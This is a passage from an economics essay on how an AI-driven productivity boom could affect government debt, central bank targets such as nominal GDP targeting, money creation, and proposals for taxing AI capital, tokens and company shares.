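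More seriously, Bales justified the fall in interest rates partly by lower inflation, but kept inflation the same in every scenario. Lower inflation also slows nominal GDP growth. If it caused the whole 1.2-point drop in rates, nominal growth would fall by 1.2 points too, cancelling the gain from cheaper borrowing. Debt would then be at least 139 percent of GDP in 2056, not 113, and somewhat higher at first because old bonds would keep paying the old rates. The gain would remain if rates fell for other reasons, such as greater confidence in the government's finances.

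### Smaller estimates

The OECD expects AI to help its members' finances only modestly. Filiz Unsal, a deputy director there, told Reuters that a productivity surge would lower public debt in 2036 by 10 points, from about 150 percent of output, if it also increased employment. The larger economy alone would lower the debt ratio by roughly that much. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD working paper, estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. Over ten years, that would make economies 4 to 9 percent larger and reduce a debt ratio of 150 percent to between 137 and 144 percent.

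The benefit would be smaller in some countries with very large debts. OECD research found that Italy and Japan could gain only half as much productivity as the United States because their firms adopt AI more slowly and fewer of their industries can benefit from it.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects a smaller boom that fades. It estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal. Most of the additional growth would come early, and after that the economy would be larger but grow at close to its old rate. In Dynan and colleagues' shared-gains scenario, GDP is 5 percent higher after ten years and 16 percent higher after thirty.

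Gaudette and Moller combined Penn Wharton's growth estimates with CBO's rules for how the budget responds, and found that federal debt would be about $435 billion lower in 2035, or roughly 1 percent of GDP. A slightly larger economy would lower the debt-to-GDP ratio by about another 2 percentage points. Their memo puts the reduction in the 2035 deficit at 0.3 percent of GDP in the main text and 0.1 percent in a note, but both are too small to matter much. They also noted that revenue could fall at first, because companies can deduct the cost of their AI investments from taxable profits.

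Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton model, doubts that even a larger boom would help much. New Social Security benefits rise with wages, and he told Reuters that the government's labor costs would also rise if productivity raised private wages. Dynan and colleagues similarly worry that the projected savings on spending will not last.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from their assumptions about interest rates. In Dynan and colleagues' shared-gains scenario, each 0.1 percentage point of added growth lowers the 2056 debt ratio by about 8 points if interest rates rise, and by about 10 if they do not. In the KfW study, the same added growth lowers the ratio by about 12 points with constant rates and by 18 to 20 with falling ones. Most of the difference disappears when both studies hold rates constant, and the higher revenue in the KfW study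 probably accounts for much of the rest.

Comparisons also depend on what would happen without AI. Kevin Khang of the investment company Vanguard told Reuters that AI would most likely raise US growth to 3 percent a year and that debt would then reach about 120 percent of GDP by the late 2030s. CBO projects about the same debt with much slower growth. Khang still thinks AI would help greatly, because he expects debt to reach 180 percent of GDP if AI disappoints and investors demand higher interest rates.

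The Trump administration also assumes growth of 3 percent. But according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, it expects the deficit to halve over ten years because it counts on higher tariff revenue and lower interest rates. Forecasts that assume the same growth can therefore differ widely on debt.

The KfW simulation assumes that the productivity gains start immediately, and a delay would reduce the total benefit. Christian Keller of Barclays warned that a recession could make investors nervous about government finances before any AI boom arrived.

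### Falling prices and transformative growth

The studies provide little evidence on whether falling prices would increase the real burden of debt. Inflation is the same in all of KfW's scenarios, and Dynan and colleagues changed productivity, employment and the distribution of income but kept CBO's inflation forecast. The Brookings and Yale scenarios differ in growth, jobs, health or government aid, but not in whether prices fall.

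Unexpected deflation could cancel much of the improvement. By the earlier estimate, a lasting change from 2 percent inflation to 2 percent deflation would give bondholders a gain of about 22 percent of GDP, even if interest rates on new bonds fell to match. That is more than half of the 39-point improvement in the shared-gains scenario. Over ten years, the same change would raise the debt ratio by about 17 points, nearly as much as the boom lowers it in Yale's best case. Social Security would also save less, because benefits could not fall with prices.

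Deflation is most plausible in the scenario where all the gains go to capital. Rich households save a larger share of their income, so total spending could fall persistently short of what the economy can produce. Dynan and colleagues noted this possibility but did not pursue its consequences. A long shortage of spending could lower prices and put people out of work, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model, and the debt ratio would then exceed 126 percent.

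The simulated booms are also small by the standards of transformative AI. According to Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, the technology boom of the late 1990s added about 1 percentage point to annual productivity growth from 1995 to 2005. Dynan and colleagues' fastest scenario has a similar boost lasting thirty years, which leaves GDP 35 percent above CBO's projection by the end. An economy growing by 10 percent a year would be that far above the projection in less than four years.

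Simply scaling up the results to much faster growth would be misleading, because the budget rules behind them would become unrealistic. If discretionary spending rose only with inflation for ten years while output grew by 10 percent a year, it would fall from 6.1 percent of GDP to about 2.4 percent. The projected budget would look excellent, but it would depend on Congress letting spending on defense, research and transportation shrink to well under half its present share of the economy.

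## What central banks should aim for when productivity surges

Budget forecasts put inflation near 2 percent because central banks aim for that rate. If output grew by 6 percent a year, hitting the target would require total spending in the economy to grow by about 8 percent a year. A central bank could instead keep prices stable, with spending growth of 6 percent, or hold spending growth at 4 percent and let prices fall by about 2 percent a year. The last policy is a nominal GDP target, which keeps the money value of output on a steady path even when real growth is fast.

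### Three targets and the debt ratio

The table shows the debt ratio after ten years of 6 percent real growth, starting from 100 percent with a primary balance of zero. In the "expected" columns, lenders knew about the boom and the target when they bought all of their bonds. In the "surprise" columns, the old bonds pay 4 percent and have the maturities of today's US debt. Only new bonds carry rates that reflect the boom and the target. The real interest rate on new bonds either stays at 2 percent or rises to 6 percent, matching growth.

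| Target | Price change per year | Expected, real rate 2% | Surprise, real rate 2% | Expected, real rate 6% | Surprise, real rate 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% inflation | +2% | 68% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Stable prices | 0% | 68% | 73% | 100% | 94% |
| 4% nominal GDP growth | −1.9% | 68% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

If lenders know the central bank's target in advance, the target doesn't affect the debt ratio, because lenders adjust the interest rate they ask for. Halperin made the same point in an online comment, writing that a 5 percent nominal rate with 25 percent deflation is still a real rate of about 30 percent.

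If both the boom and the target are unexpected, the nominal GDP target leaves the debt ratio 11 or 12 points higher than the inflation target does. The gap would keep growing after ten years, because almost a fifth of US debt matures later than that.

The surprise benefits different people depending on what happens to real interest rates. Under the nominal GDP target, if real rates stay at 2 percent while prices fall, new bonds pay almost nothing and owners of old 4 percent bonds get a windfall. If real rates rise to 6 percent, new bonds also pay 4 percent, so old bonds keep their market price. Bondholders can then buy more than they expected, but so can the average citizen, and the debt stays the same size relative to the economy. Under the inflation target, with real rates at 6 percent, new bonds would pay about 8 percent, old bonds would lose much of their value, and taxpayers would gain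 at the lenders' expense.

In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin took a one-for-one rise in real rates as the benchmark and concluded that AI is "not a magic solution to our debt problem". Scott Sumner, long one of the best-known advocates of nominal GDP targeting, agreed in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy* (2026) and gave up his earlier belief that AI might solve the problem.

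### The case for letting prices fall

George Selgin argued in *Less Than Zero* (1997) that the best inflation rate is below zero when productivity is rising. Jang's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* summarizes the argument. Selgin distinguished deflation caused by a collapse in spending from deflation caused by cheaper production. To stop the second kind, he argued, a central bank has to create money, which enters the economy through credit markets and pushes interest rates too low. Businesses then borrow for projects that fail once rates return to normal. Selgin proposed a "productivity norm" under which total spending stays steady, prices fall when productivity improves, and prices rise when supply shrinks.

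Selgin's account of booms and busts is most convincing when the central bank cuts rates in response to unexpected productivity gains. If everyone already expects 2 percent inflation, lenders add it to the interest rate they charge, so a steady inflation target does not have to hold real rates down.

David Beckworth, who hosted the Mercatus interview, has applied the idea to AGI. In the example Jang reported, AGI raises real growth to 6 percent a year, and the central bank keeps nominal income growing at 4 percent. Beckworth thinks that forcing prices up by 2 percent in that economy would risk asset bubbles. He also told Jang that falling prices are a simpler way to share the gains from AI than taxing and redistributing them, because everyone who buys things benefits.

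The advantage of letting prices fall, rather than targeting inflation, is smaller than it sounds. With 2 percent inflation, the average person's money income would rise by about 8 percent a year and buy just as much as an income rising by 4 percent while prices fell. Falling prices mainly help people whose incomes or savings are fixed in money, such as bondholders and retirees with fixed company pensions. Someone who loses a job and has no savings gains nothing, as Jang acknowledged: "You cannot buy discounted products with money you do not have." Jang also warned that a company with a monopoly on advanced AI could keep the cost savings as profit. Prices would then fall less, and a central bank with a nominal GDP target would have no reason to respond, because it targets only total spending.

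### One price change or a hundred

Daniele Caratelli and Basil Halperin reached a similar conclusion about policy by studying the cost of changing prices. Economists call this a menu cost, after what a restaurant spends on printing new menus. The term also covers the time a shop owner spends deciding what to charge.

Halperin explained the argument with a town of 100 firms, one of which becomes more productive. Suppose every firm charges $10 and the productive firm's costs fall by half, so its price should be half of everyone else's. If it cuts its price to $5 and the others do nothing, the average price falls to $9.95 and only one firm has paid a menu cost. A central bank that targets an average of $10 has to raise spending until the other 99 firms charge $10.05 and the productive firm charges $5.03. Relative prices are the same, but all 100 firms have paid a menu cost.

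The standard textbook model favors stable inflation because it assumes that each firm can change its price only at random times. When prices in general rise or fall, some firms are left with outdated prices, so customers buy too much from some firms and too little from others. Taken literally, the model supports zero inflation rather than 2 percent.

Halperin prefers the menu-cost model because it fits online price data collected by the economist Alberto Cavallo. In those data, firms rarely make very small price changes, and they changed prices more often after a large shock, COVID. But Halperin says that economists still disagree about which model is better, and that nobody has properly compared sticky prices with sticky wages or debts.

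The example of the 100 firms may also fit transformative AI poorly. Suppose 99 of them double their productivity. If the central bank keeps wages constant, all 99 have to cut their prices. If it lets wages double, those firms can keep charging $10 and only the remaining firm has to raise its price, to about $20, so the average price barely moves. The menu-cost argument supports falling prices when AI transforms a few industries, but it can support stable prices when AI transforms nearly all of them. In practice, productivity would rise by different amounts in different industries, and most firms would have to change their prices under any target.

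AI could also make menu costs less important. Halperin mentioned Walmart's electronic shelf labels and AI agents that shop for people. Beckworth still expected wages and debts to remain fixed in money terms, because people prefer such contracts.

In a March 2026 interview, Halperin said he hoped to release a paper called "Optimal Monetary Policy for the Singularity" that summer. He said it starts from the idea that if AI raises the neutral rate, a central bank will cause inflation if it doesn't raise its policy rate to match, and unemployment if it sets the rate too high.

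### Why steady nominal income protects borrowers

James Bullard, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, supports nominal GDP targeting because most debts are fixed in money terms. Kevin Sheedy made the same case in *Debt and Incomplete Financial Markets* (2014). Borrowers promise fixed payments without knowing what they will earn. If the central bank keeps average money income on a steady path, borrowers can plan on that income.

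Suppose a household earns $100,000 and owes $200,000 on an interest-only loan, and its income grows with the economy. Under a 4 percent nominal GDP target, it earns $148,000 after ten years, and the loan equals 135 percent of its income, whatever happens to real growth. Under a 2 percent inflation target, the loan equals 92 percent of its income after ten years if real growth is 6 percent a year, but 164 percent if real growth is zero. Under the nominal GDP target, prices rise by 4 percent a year when growth stops, which protects the borrower, and fall during a boom, which gives the lender a share of the gains.

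A nominal GDP target makes ordinary government bonds behave much like the bonds linked to nominal GDP that Shiller and others proposed. The government gets the same benefits and drawbacks, but the Treasury does not have to create a new market.

The protection is weaker for borrowers who live on wages. If the labor share fell from 60 to 50 percent over ten years while nominal GDP grew by 4 percent a year, total wages would grow by only 2.1 percent. The central bank could target wages instead, which Halperin described as another version of the same policy. In this example, keeping total wages growing at 4 percent would require nominal GDP to grow by 5.9 percent. With real growth of 6 percent, prices would then be almost stable.

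### The case for keeping 2 percent

Lenders, employers and unions have planned around 2 percent inflation, and a central bank that changes its target once may do so again. In the Jackson Hole speech *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) called 2 percent "a firm, fixed target". Lenzu concluded that AI does not require central banks to redefine their objectives, only to adjust how they pursue them.

A target that sometimes allows higher inflation is especially hard to keep credible. Under a 4 percent nominal GDP target, inflation would be 3 percent when real growth was 1 percent. Beckworth acknowledged in the Mercatus Center interview that after four or five years of above-target inflation, central banks risk losing public confidence if they keep ignoring supply shocks. As a milder step, he suggested keeping the inflation target but checking it against nominal GDP growth equal to estimated potential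 growth plus 2 percent. If potential growth rose to 6 percent, that benchmark would be 8 percent, twice the nominal growth rate in his AGI example.

If AI causes a slump, the lower bound on interest rates is a serious objection to letting prices fall. With prices falling by 2 percent a year and a real rate of 2 percent, the nominal rate would be zero, and the central bank would have no room to cut. If an AI boom raised the real rate to 6 percent, the nominal rate would be about 4 percent, leaving as much room to cut as an ordinary economy has under a 2 percent inflation target. In the slump that Fornaro and Wolf modeled, however, weak spending lowers the neutral rate, so a policy that also lowered inflation would leave even less room to cut.

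A central bank could help by promising to make up for lost spending. In *Monetary Policy in a New Era* (2017), former Fed chair Ben Bernanke proposed a temporary version for inflation, under which the Fed would respond to interest rates hitting zero by keeping them low until it had made up the shortfall in prices. A nominal GDP target can make such a promise permanent if it specifies the level of spending in each future year, not just its growth rate, because a shortfall one year then requires faster growth the next.

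Employers find it hard to cut pay, which is another reason to keep some inflation. Average money wages would still rise by 4 percent a year under the nominal GDP target if workers kept their share of income. But suppose AI lowers the real wage that employers will pay translators by 3 percent a year. Translators' money wages then have to fall by about 1 percent a year if inflation is 2 percent, and by almost 5 percent if prices are falling by 1.9 percent. If translators or their employers resist such cuts, more translators lose their jobs.

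One practical advantage of a nominal GDP target in a boom, though, is that the central bank does not have to estimate potential output, which it could easily misjudge.

### The Federal Reserve's dispute over AI

No Federal Reserve official has proposed letting prices fall. Officials disagree about whether expected productivity gains should change interest rates now. Before becoming chair, Warsh argued that AI's effect on supply justified low rates, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). He was following the example of Alan Greenspan, who as Fed chair in the mid-1990s resisted calls for higher rates because he thought productivity was rising faster than the official data showed.

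Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, replied that the right response depends on whether people expect the boom. The 1990s boom was a surprise in 1995, so supply grew before spending did. By 1999 people knew about it, and companies and shareholders were already spending the expected gains. Goolsbee thought 2026 might be more like 1999. If so, keeping rates low would let inflation rise, as in the St. Louis Fed's simulation of AI optimism, and force the Fed to raise rates further later.

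In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, Alberto Musalem (2026) added that the productivity boom may not have started. Staff at the St. Louis Fed, which he heads, estimated only a 25 percent chance that the US economy was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026. Output per hour had grown by just 0.8 percent in the first quarter. Musalem also rejected the argument that encouraging investment in AI would justify low rates. If investors doubted that inflation would return to target, they would demand higher long-term rates, which would discourage investment.

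The 1990s support low rates less than they seem to. Greenspan's Fed held rates steady as the economy sped up, rather than cutting them. Musalem pointed out that the Fed kept its policy rate above 5 percent while core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, fell from about 3 percent toward 2, so the real rate rose above 3 percent. The Fed cut rates in 1998 because of a financial crisis, then raised them in 1999 and 2000. Smaller deficits, lower defense spending and cheap imports also held inflation down in those years. In the autumn of 2026, with a policy rate of about 3.9 percent and core inflation of 3.3 percent, the real rate was little more than half a point.

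Inflation has since pushed the committee toward higher rates. In October it left its rate between 3.75 and 4 percent, but Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack voted for a quarter-point increase (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*). Nearly all officials expected an increase in December, and most worried that inflation could persist even after the effects of tariffs and AI construction faded (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed minutes*).

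Warsh has become more cautious too. At Jackson Hole, he said that the findings of a new Fed task force on productivity and jobs would not affect current decisions. In a November speech, he spent more time than in earlier ones on the risks of job losses and a fall in share prices, but did not mention inflation (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, described the idea that AI will lower inflation as a long-run bet, made at a time when AI is clearly adding to inflation.

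Interest rates may not fall even if productivity surges. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November that permanently faster productivity growth could raise rates even if inflation declined, because companies would want to borrow more. Halperin worried about countries that would face those higher rates without sharing in the growth. He compared them to Latin American countries in the 1980s, when high US interest rates contributed to a wave of debt crises.

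A nominal GDP target would not have justified low rates in 2026 either, because CBO expects nominal GDP to grow by about 5.1 percent this year, faster than Beckworth's 4 percent target. Selgin and Beckworth want the central bank to let productivity gains lower prices, whereas cutting rates because of those gains would increase spending and offset part of the fall in prices.

### Creating money to pay for transfers

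People with higher incomes want to hold more money. So if AI makes output grow faster than the money supply, as Musk expects, it is partly true that a government could create money to pay for transfers or retire its debt without causing inflation.

But a government earns much less from this than Musk's comparison suggests. Its clearest profit comes from banknotes, which cost almost nothing to make and pay no interest. US currency in circulation is worth roughly $2.4 trillion, or 7.5 percent of GDP. If it stays at that share, the value of new notes each year is:

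**profit from new currency = 7.5% of GDP × n / (1 + n)**

Here n is the growth rate of nominal GDP. At 8.1 percent growth, the profit is about 0.56 percent of GDP a year, or $180 billion in today's economy, and at 4 percent growth it is 0.29 percent. So the government would earn about a quarter of a percent of GDP more each year under a 2 percent inflation target than under a 4 percent nominal GDP target.

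Dividing $180 billion equally would give each American a little over $500 a year, far less than the $15,000 basic income that Dynan and colleagues considered. Faster money creation could not close that gap, because the profit in the formula can never exceed 7.5 percent of GDP, less than half the cost of the basic income. High inflation would also make people hold less cash, and they may stop using it for other reasons.

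Most money is bank deposits, which banks create when they lend. Deposits and currency together equal roughly 70 percent of US GDP, so with 8.1 percent growth they would increase by about 5 percent of GDP a year. If the government could create all of this new money itself and pay no interest on it, it could cover about a third of the basic income. But it would have to stop banks from creating deposits, which would make it much harder for households and firms to borrow.

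The Treasury could also sell bonds to pay for transfers, and the Fed could buy the bonds with new reserves, which are deposits that banks hold at the Fed. But the Fed, like the Bank of Japan, pays interest on reserves. At 3.9 percent, $1 trillion of new reserves would cost $39 billion a year, about as much as the same amount of short-term Treasury debt. If the Fed paid 0.1 percentage points less than the Treasury, reserves worth 10 percent of GDP would save the government only 0.01 percent of GDP a year.

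As in Japan, the cost of paying interest on bank reserves would rise as soon as interest rates did. The Fed could refuse to pay interest, but banks would then try to lend the reserves or buy other assets with them. Short-term rates would fall toward zero, and the Fed would lose control of inflation unless it forced banks to keep the reserves without interest. Banks would probably pass much of the lost interest on to depositors and borrowers, so the requirement would work like a tax.

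Creating money to pay for transfers makes more sense in a slump, when interest rates are zero and spending is too low. The central bank then pays no interest on reserves until rates rise, and the extra spending helps it meet its target. Beckworth (2020) proposed giving the Fed "explicit but constrained access to a standing fiscal facility" in that situation, combined with a target for the level of spending or prices. The target would limit the transfers. If spending were 3 percent below its planned path, they would stop once it had returned to that path, even if the government still had bills to pay.

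### When the budget guides the central bank

Economists call it fiscal dominance when a central bank sets interest rates to help the government pay its debts. A heavily indebted government has a strong reason to want low rates, and a forecast that AI will soon lower inflation gives it an argument for them.

That pressure already exists in the United States. The Trump administration's deficit forecast assumes lower interest rates, and President Trump is trying to fire Cook, one of the two officials who voted for higher rates in October. According to Irwin, the White House accuses Cook of mortgage fraud, which Cook's lawyers call a pretext. Rugaber reported that the Supreme Court has allowed Cook to stay while the case continues. According to Fortune (2026), Warsh told the Senate in April that the Fed's independence is essential and that inflation is a choice the Fed must answer for.

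Once lenders expect the central bank to favor the budget, they demand higher interest rates to cover the inflation they expect and the risk of more. The United States experienced this in the 1970s, when the Fed overestimated productivity growth and let inflation take hold. As Musalem recalled, nominal interest rates then stayed high long after inflation had begun to fall, so real rates were high for years. An extra half percentage point of interest on its debt would eventually cost the US government nearly as much as it would earn from issuing new currency in a 6 percent boom.

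## Proposals to raise revenue in an automated economy

Newly created money would cover only a small part of what a government might need in an AI boom, so taxes or public ownership of companies would have to provide the rest. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) worked out which taxes would suit an economy with little paid work. In the first stage of their argument, people earn less from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use much of the output, and even consumption becomes too small a tax base.

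### From wages to consumption

The most a government can collect from wages depends on the labor share. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the limit is:

**maximum labor tax revenue / output = L / (1 + εL)**

The most revenue a wage tax can raise depends on the labor share and on ε (epsilon), which measures how much less people work when taxes reduce their pay. If ε is 0.5, the tax can raise at most 46 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent, but only 18 percent when the share is 20 percent. Collecting that 18 percent would require a 91 percent tax on wages.

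People who live off their capital also pay a consumption tax. If the tax adds 25 percent to prices, every $100 buys $80 worth of goods, whether its owner earned it this year or saved it long ago. The tax therefore has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. It does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend.

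A tax on the returns to capital discourages saving. In *Basil Halperin*, an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Halperin compared it to a consumption tax that rises the longer people wait to spend. If savings earn 10 percent a year and the government takes 30 percent of the return, a saver has about 3 percent less after one year than without the tax, and 56 percent less after thirty. With returns of 3 percent, the loss after thirty years is only 23 percent, so the tax distorts saving more in a boom, when returns are higher. Halperin was answering Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who want to tax capital because a few people own most of it and could gain too much power.

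Korinek and Lockwood calculated that replacing all current American taxes would require a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent. The Center for American Progress estimated that stabilizing the debt would require 2.6 percent of GDP. A 4 percent tax on all consumption would raise that amount, as would an 8 percent tax if exemptions removed half the base. European countries tax consumption through a value-added tax (VAT), which refunds the tax businesses pay on their purchases, but the US federal government has no VAT.

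The usual objection to consumption taxes is that poor households spend a larger share of their income than rich ones. Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter version of the paper, suggests taxing income minus savings at progressive rates. Someone who earned $1 million and saved $800,000 would pay tax on $200,000. The article discloses that Korinek has an unpaid advisory position at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

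A new consumption tax could also recover part of the windfall that unexpected deflation gives bondholders, but only if the central bank lets consumer prices rise by the amount of the tax. If the central bank keeps the price index on target, wages and producers' prices have to fall, and bonds keep their buying power.

High consumption tax rates would lead to evasion and push people toward untaxed activities, and the damage grows roughly with the square of the rate. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect governments to set higher rates where evasion is hard, as with digital services. If consumption taxes still raise too little, they think some tax on the ordinary return to capital becomes worthwhile.

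### Land and other scarce resources

Economists use "rent" for income above the minimum needed to get someone to supply something. Nobody has to be paid to create land, so a tax on its unimproved value does not reduce the supply. Owners also cannot move land abroad to avoid the tax. Korinek and Lockwood listed other possible sources of rent, including radio spectrum, satellite orbits, unique datasets and monopoly profits from AI. The supply of some sources is less fixed than it seems. A heavy tax on rare earth deposits, for example, could discourage companies from searching for new ones.

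Land value taxes would raise limited sums today. If unimproved land is worth one year's GDP and earns 4 percent of its value in rent, a 1 percent annual tax would lower its price by a fifth and raise about 0.8 percent of GDP. Land might become more valuable in an AI boom, since machines could make most other things cheaper but could not produce more land.

### The harvesting problem

In the second stage, AI systems own the capital, or a few owners who already have all they want reinvest nearly everything. If 80 percent of output went into new machines, a government that needed 25 percent of GDP would have to tax consumption at 125 percent.

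Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI capital directly, and compare choosing the rate to harvesting a growing tree. In the table, AI capital is assumed to start at 100 and grow by 20 percent a year before tax.

| Annual tax on AI capital | Revenue in the first year | Revenue ten years later | Revenue twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8 | 19.8 | 81.3 |
| 11% | 13.2 | 25.5 | 49.2 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 16.0 | 10.6 |

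A heavy tax brings in the most at first but leaves so little capital that revenue shrinks. Which path is best depends on how much people care about the future. In the basic model, the best rate is:

**tax rate = 1 − β**

Here β (beta) is how much people value satisfaction next year compared with the same satisfaction today. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. People who care less about the future would choose a higher rate.

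This rate does not depend on how fast the capital grows. Fast growth makes waiting more rewarding but also makes people richer later, and the two effects cancel, as in the Ramsey rule when γ is 1. If γ is 2, the second effect is stronger, and the best rate is about 11 percent with the growth in the table.

A 4 percent tax is heavier than its rate suggests because it applies to the capital itself as well as the return. In the table, it takes about a quarter of each year's growth. If capital grew by only 5 percent a year, it would take 84 percent of that growth. A tax this heavy may be right in the model, where people live entirely on the revenue, but it would be a mistake in an economy where capital still creates jobs and raises wages.

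Korinek and Lockwood's model leaves out public debt and foreign countries. A government that can borrow at 4 percent while AI capital grows by 20 percent gains by borrowing now and taxing that capital later. This argument fails if interest rates rise to match the return on capital, or if owners move their capital abroad before the government taxes it.

### Weinzierl's comments

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thought these changes would be less radical than they seem. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and the American income tax exempts so much saving that for most households it resembles a consumption tax. Most countries also tax capital, although standard theory advises against it. Weinzierl argues that they do so because taxing owners helps people accept the economic system as legitimate, which may be worth some lost investment.

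Weinzierl also questioned the second stage. If people still control AI, output would be so plentiful that discouraging some investment would hardly matter. If they do not, it is unclear why AI systems would let anyone tax them.

Weinzierl thought the more urgent problem was what happens to displaced workers. Korinek and Lockwood recommended a universal basic income, while Weinzierl suggested large negative tax rates, which add to people's earnings. These would encourage meaningful work that the market pays little or nothing for. Either policy would need a lot of revenue.

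### Taxes on profits and capital gains

The corporate income tax has so far collected little from the AI boom. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ending these breaks would raise only 0.2 percent of GDP.

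Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Senator Ron Wyden circulated a draft in August that would end federal tax incentives for data centers, including one that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately.

At a tax rate of 21 percent, deducting the full price of $100 of servers saves a company $21. The Treasury in effect pays for 21 percent of the servers and later takes 21 percent of what they earn, so the deduction is less generous than it looks. If the servers earn only an ordinary return, the government gets its money back with that return. If they earn a monopoly profit, it gets part of that too. In theory, such a tax collects revenue from rents without discouraging ordinary investment, provided companies cannot also deduct the interest on money they borrow to buy the servers. American companies often can deduct both, which may turn the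 tax into a subsidy. The timing is also bad for an indebted government, which has to borrow for its share of the costs years before the profits arrive.

Raising the corporate tax rate from 21 to 28 percent would bring in at most about half a percent of GDP a year at today's profits, and less if companies moved profits or intellectual property abroad.

There is more room to raise revenue from capital gains. Dynan and colleagues assumed an effective rate of only 9 percent for the richest fifth of households, partly because heirs owe no tax on gains made before they inherited. If AI shares gained $10 trillion in value, a 9 percent rate would eventually raise $900 billion, while the full top rate of 23.8 percent would raise $2.4 trillion. They cited a proposal by Zachary Liscow to end the exemption for heirs and raise existing tax rates. His proposal would not require a new kind of tax or annual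 valuations of everyone's wealth.

### Taxes on robots, computing power and tokens

Taxes on robots or computing power make it more expensive to build AI. Korinek and Lockwood compared a tax on computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, and would mostly reserve both taxes for the second stage. A tax on computing power could still raise money early. If the five largest investors in AI data centers spend almost $1 trillion in 2027, a 5 percent tax on that spending would raise up to $50 billion, about 0.16 percent of GDP. Companies could avoid the tax by building data centers abroad.

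A token tax is a charge on using AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that language models process. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for collecting the tax at the point of sale, so that the revenue goes to the country where people use the AI. Companies then couldn't avoid the tax by moving their servers. Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumers' use but exempt businesses, because a tax on business use would add to costs at every stage of production. If businesses buy most AI services, that exemption would leave little to tax.

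Defining what to tax is also difficult. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked, "What counts as one robot?" Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would take money from the AI industry, but the proposal does not specify the tax, according to the Tax Foundation.

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August. Large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. Companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, would pay if they used the models to reduce labor costs.

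The bill has no general exemption for sales to businesses, according to the summary in Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Casar argues that the tax would help offset the tax advantage companies get from automating jobs. This is a fair challenge to Korinek and Lockwood's exemption, since Dynan and colleagues also cited research showing the tax code favors machines over workers. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing automation can steer inventors toward tools that help workers, but expect this to stop working once labor has lost most of its value.

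The bill would raise little compared with the deficit. At a rate of 3 percent, it would raise $30 billion from each $1 trillion of AI revenue. Raising 2.6 percent of GDP at that rate would require AI companies to have about $28 trillion of revenue, nearly as much as today's GDP.

### Windfall clauses and public shareholdings

A windfall clause is a company's voluntary promise to share its profits widely if they become extraordinarily large. It does little to discourage investment, but a company that never made the promise owes nothing, and the money may not go to the government.

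Public shareholdings would give the government a firmer claim, and very different people support the idea. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate shares under one proposal and that Anthropic was staying out. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to a US fund.

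Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan on June 18. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares. It follows a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz in *Sharing the Algorithm*. Even a company without profits can pay in shares, and the government does not have to borrow to buy them.

Dynan and colleagues saw other advantages of government share ownership over an ordinary tax. Companies try to reduce their taxable profits so that they can pay shareholders more, and a government that owns shares benefits from those efforts. A future Congress would also find it harder to give up shares than to cut a tax rate.

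A large enough government stake in capital could offset the revenue lost when income shifts from labor to capital. At the approximate federal tax rates given earlier, a 10-point fall in the labor share costs the government 1.2 percent of GDP. If the government owned about 13 percent of all capital, its share of the added capital income would cover that loss. With capital worth three times GDP, the stake would be worth about 40 percent of GDP. Altman's 5 percent would offset a little over a third of the loss, and only if all the added capital income went to the companies in the fund.

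Buying shares with borrowed money is riskier. Dynan and colleagues called it "a leveraged bet" and compared it to what Japan's government has done for decades. Suppose a government borrows 10 percent of GDP at 4 percent interest and buys shares that return 8 percent a year while prices rise by 2 percent a year. After ten years, the shares are worth 21.6 percent of the original GDP, and the debt has grown to 14.8 percent. If the shares earn the same real return but prices fall by 2 percent a year, the shares are worth only 14.5 percent, slightly less than the debt. If the shares instead lose half their initial value, they are worth 5 percent, about a third of the debt.

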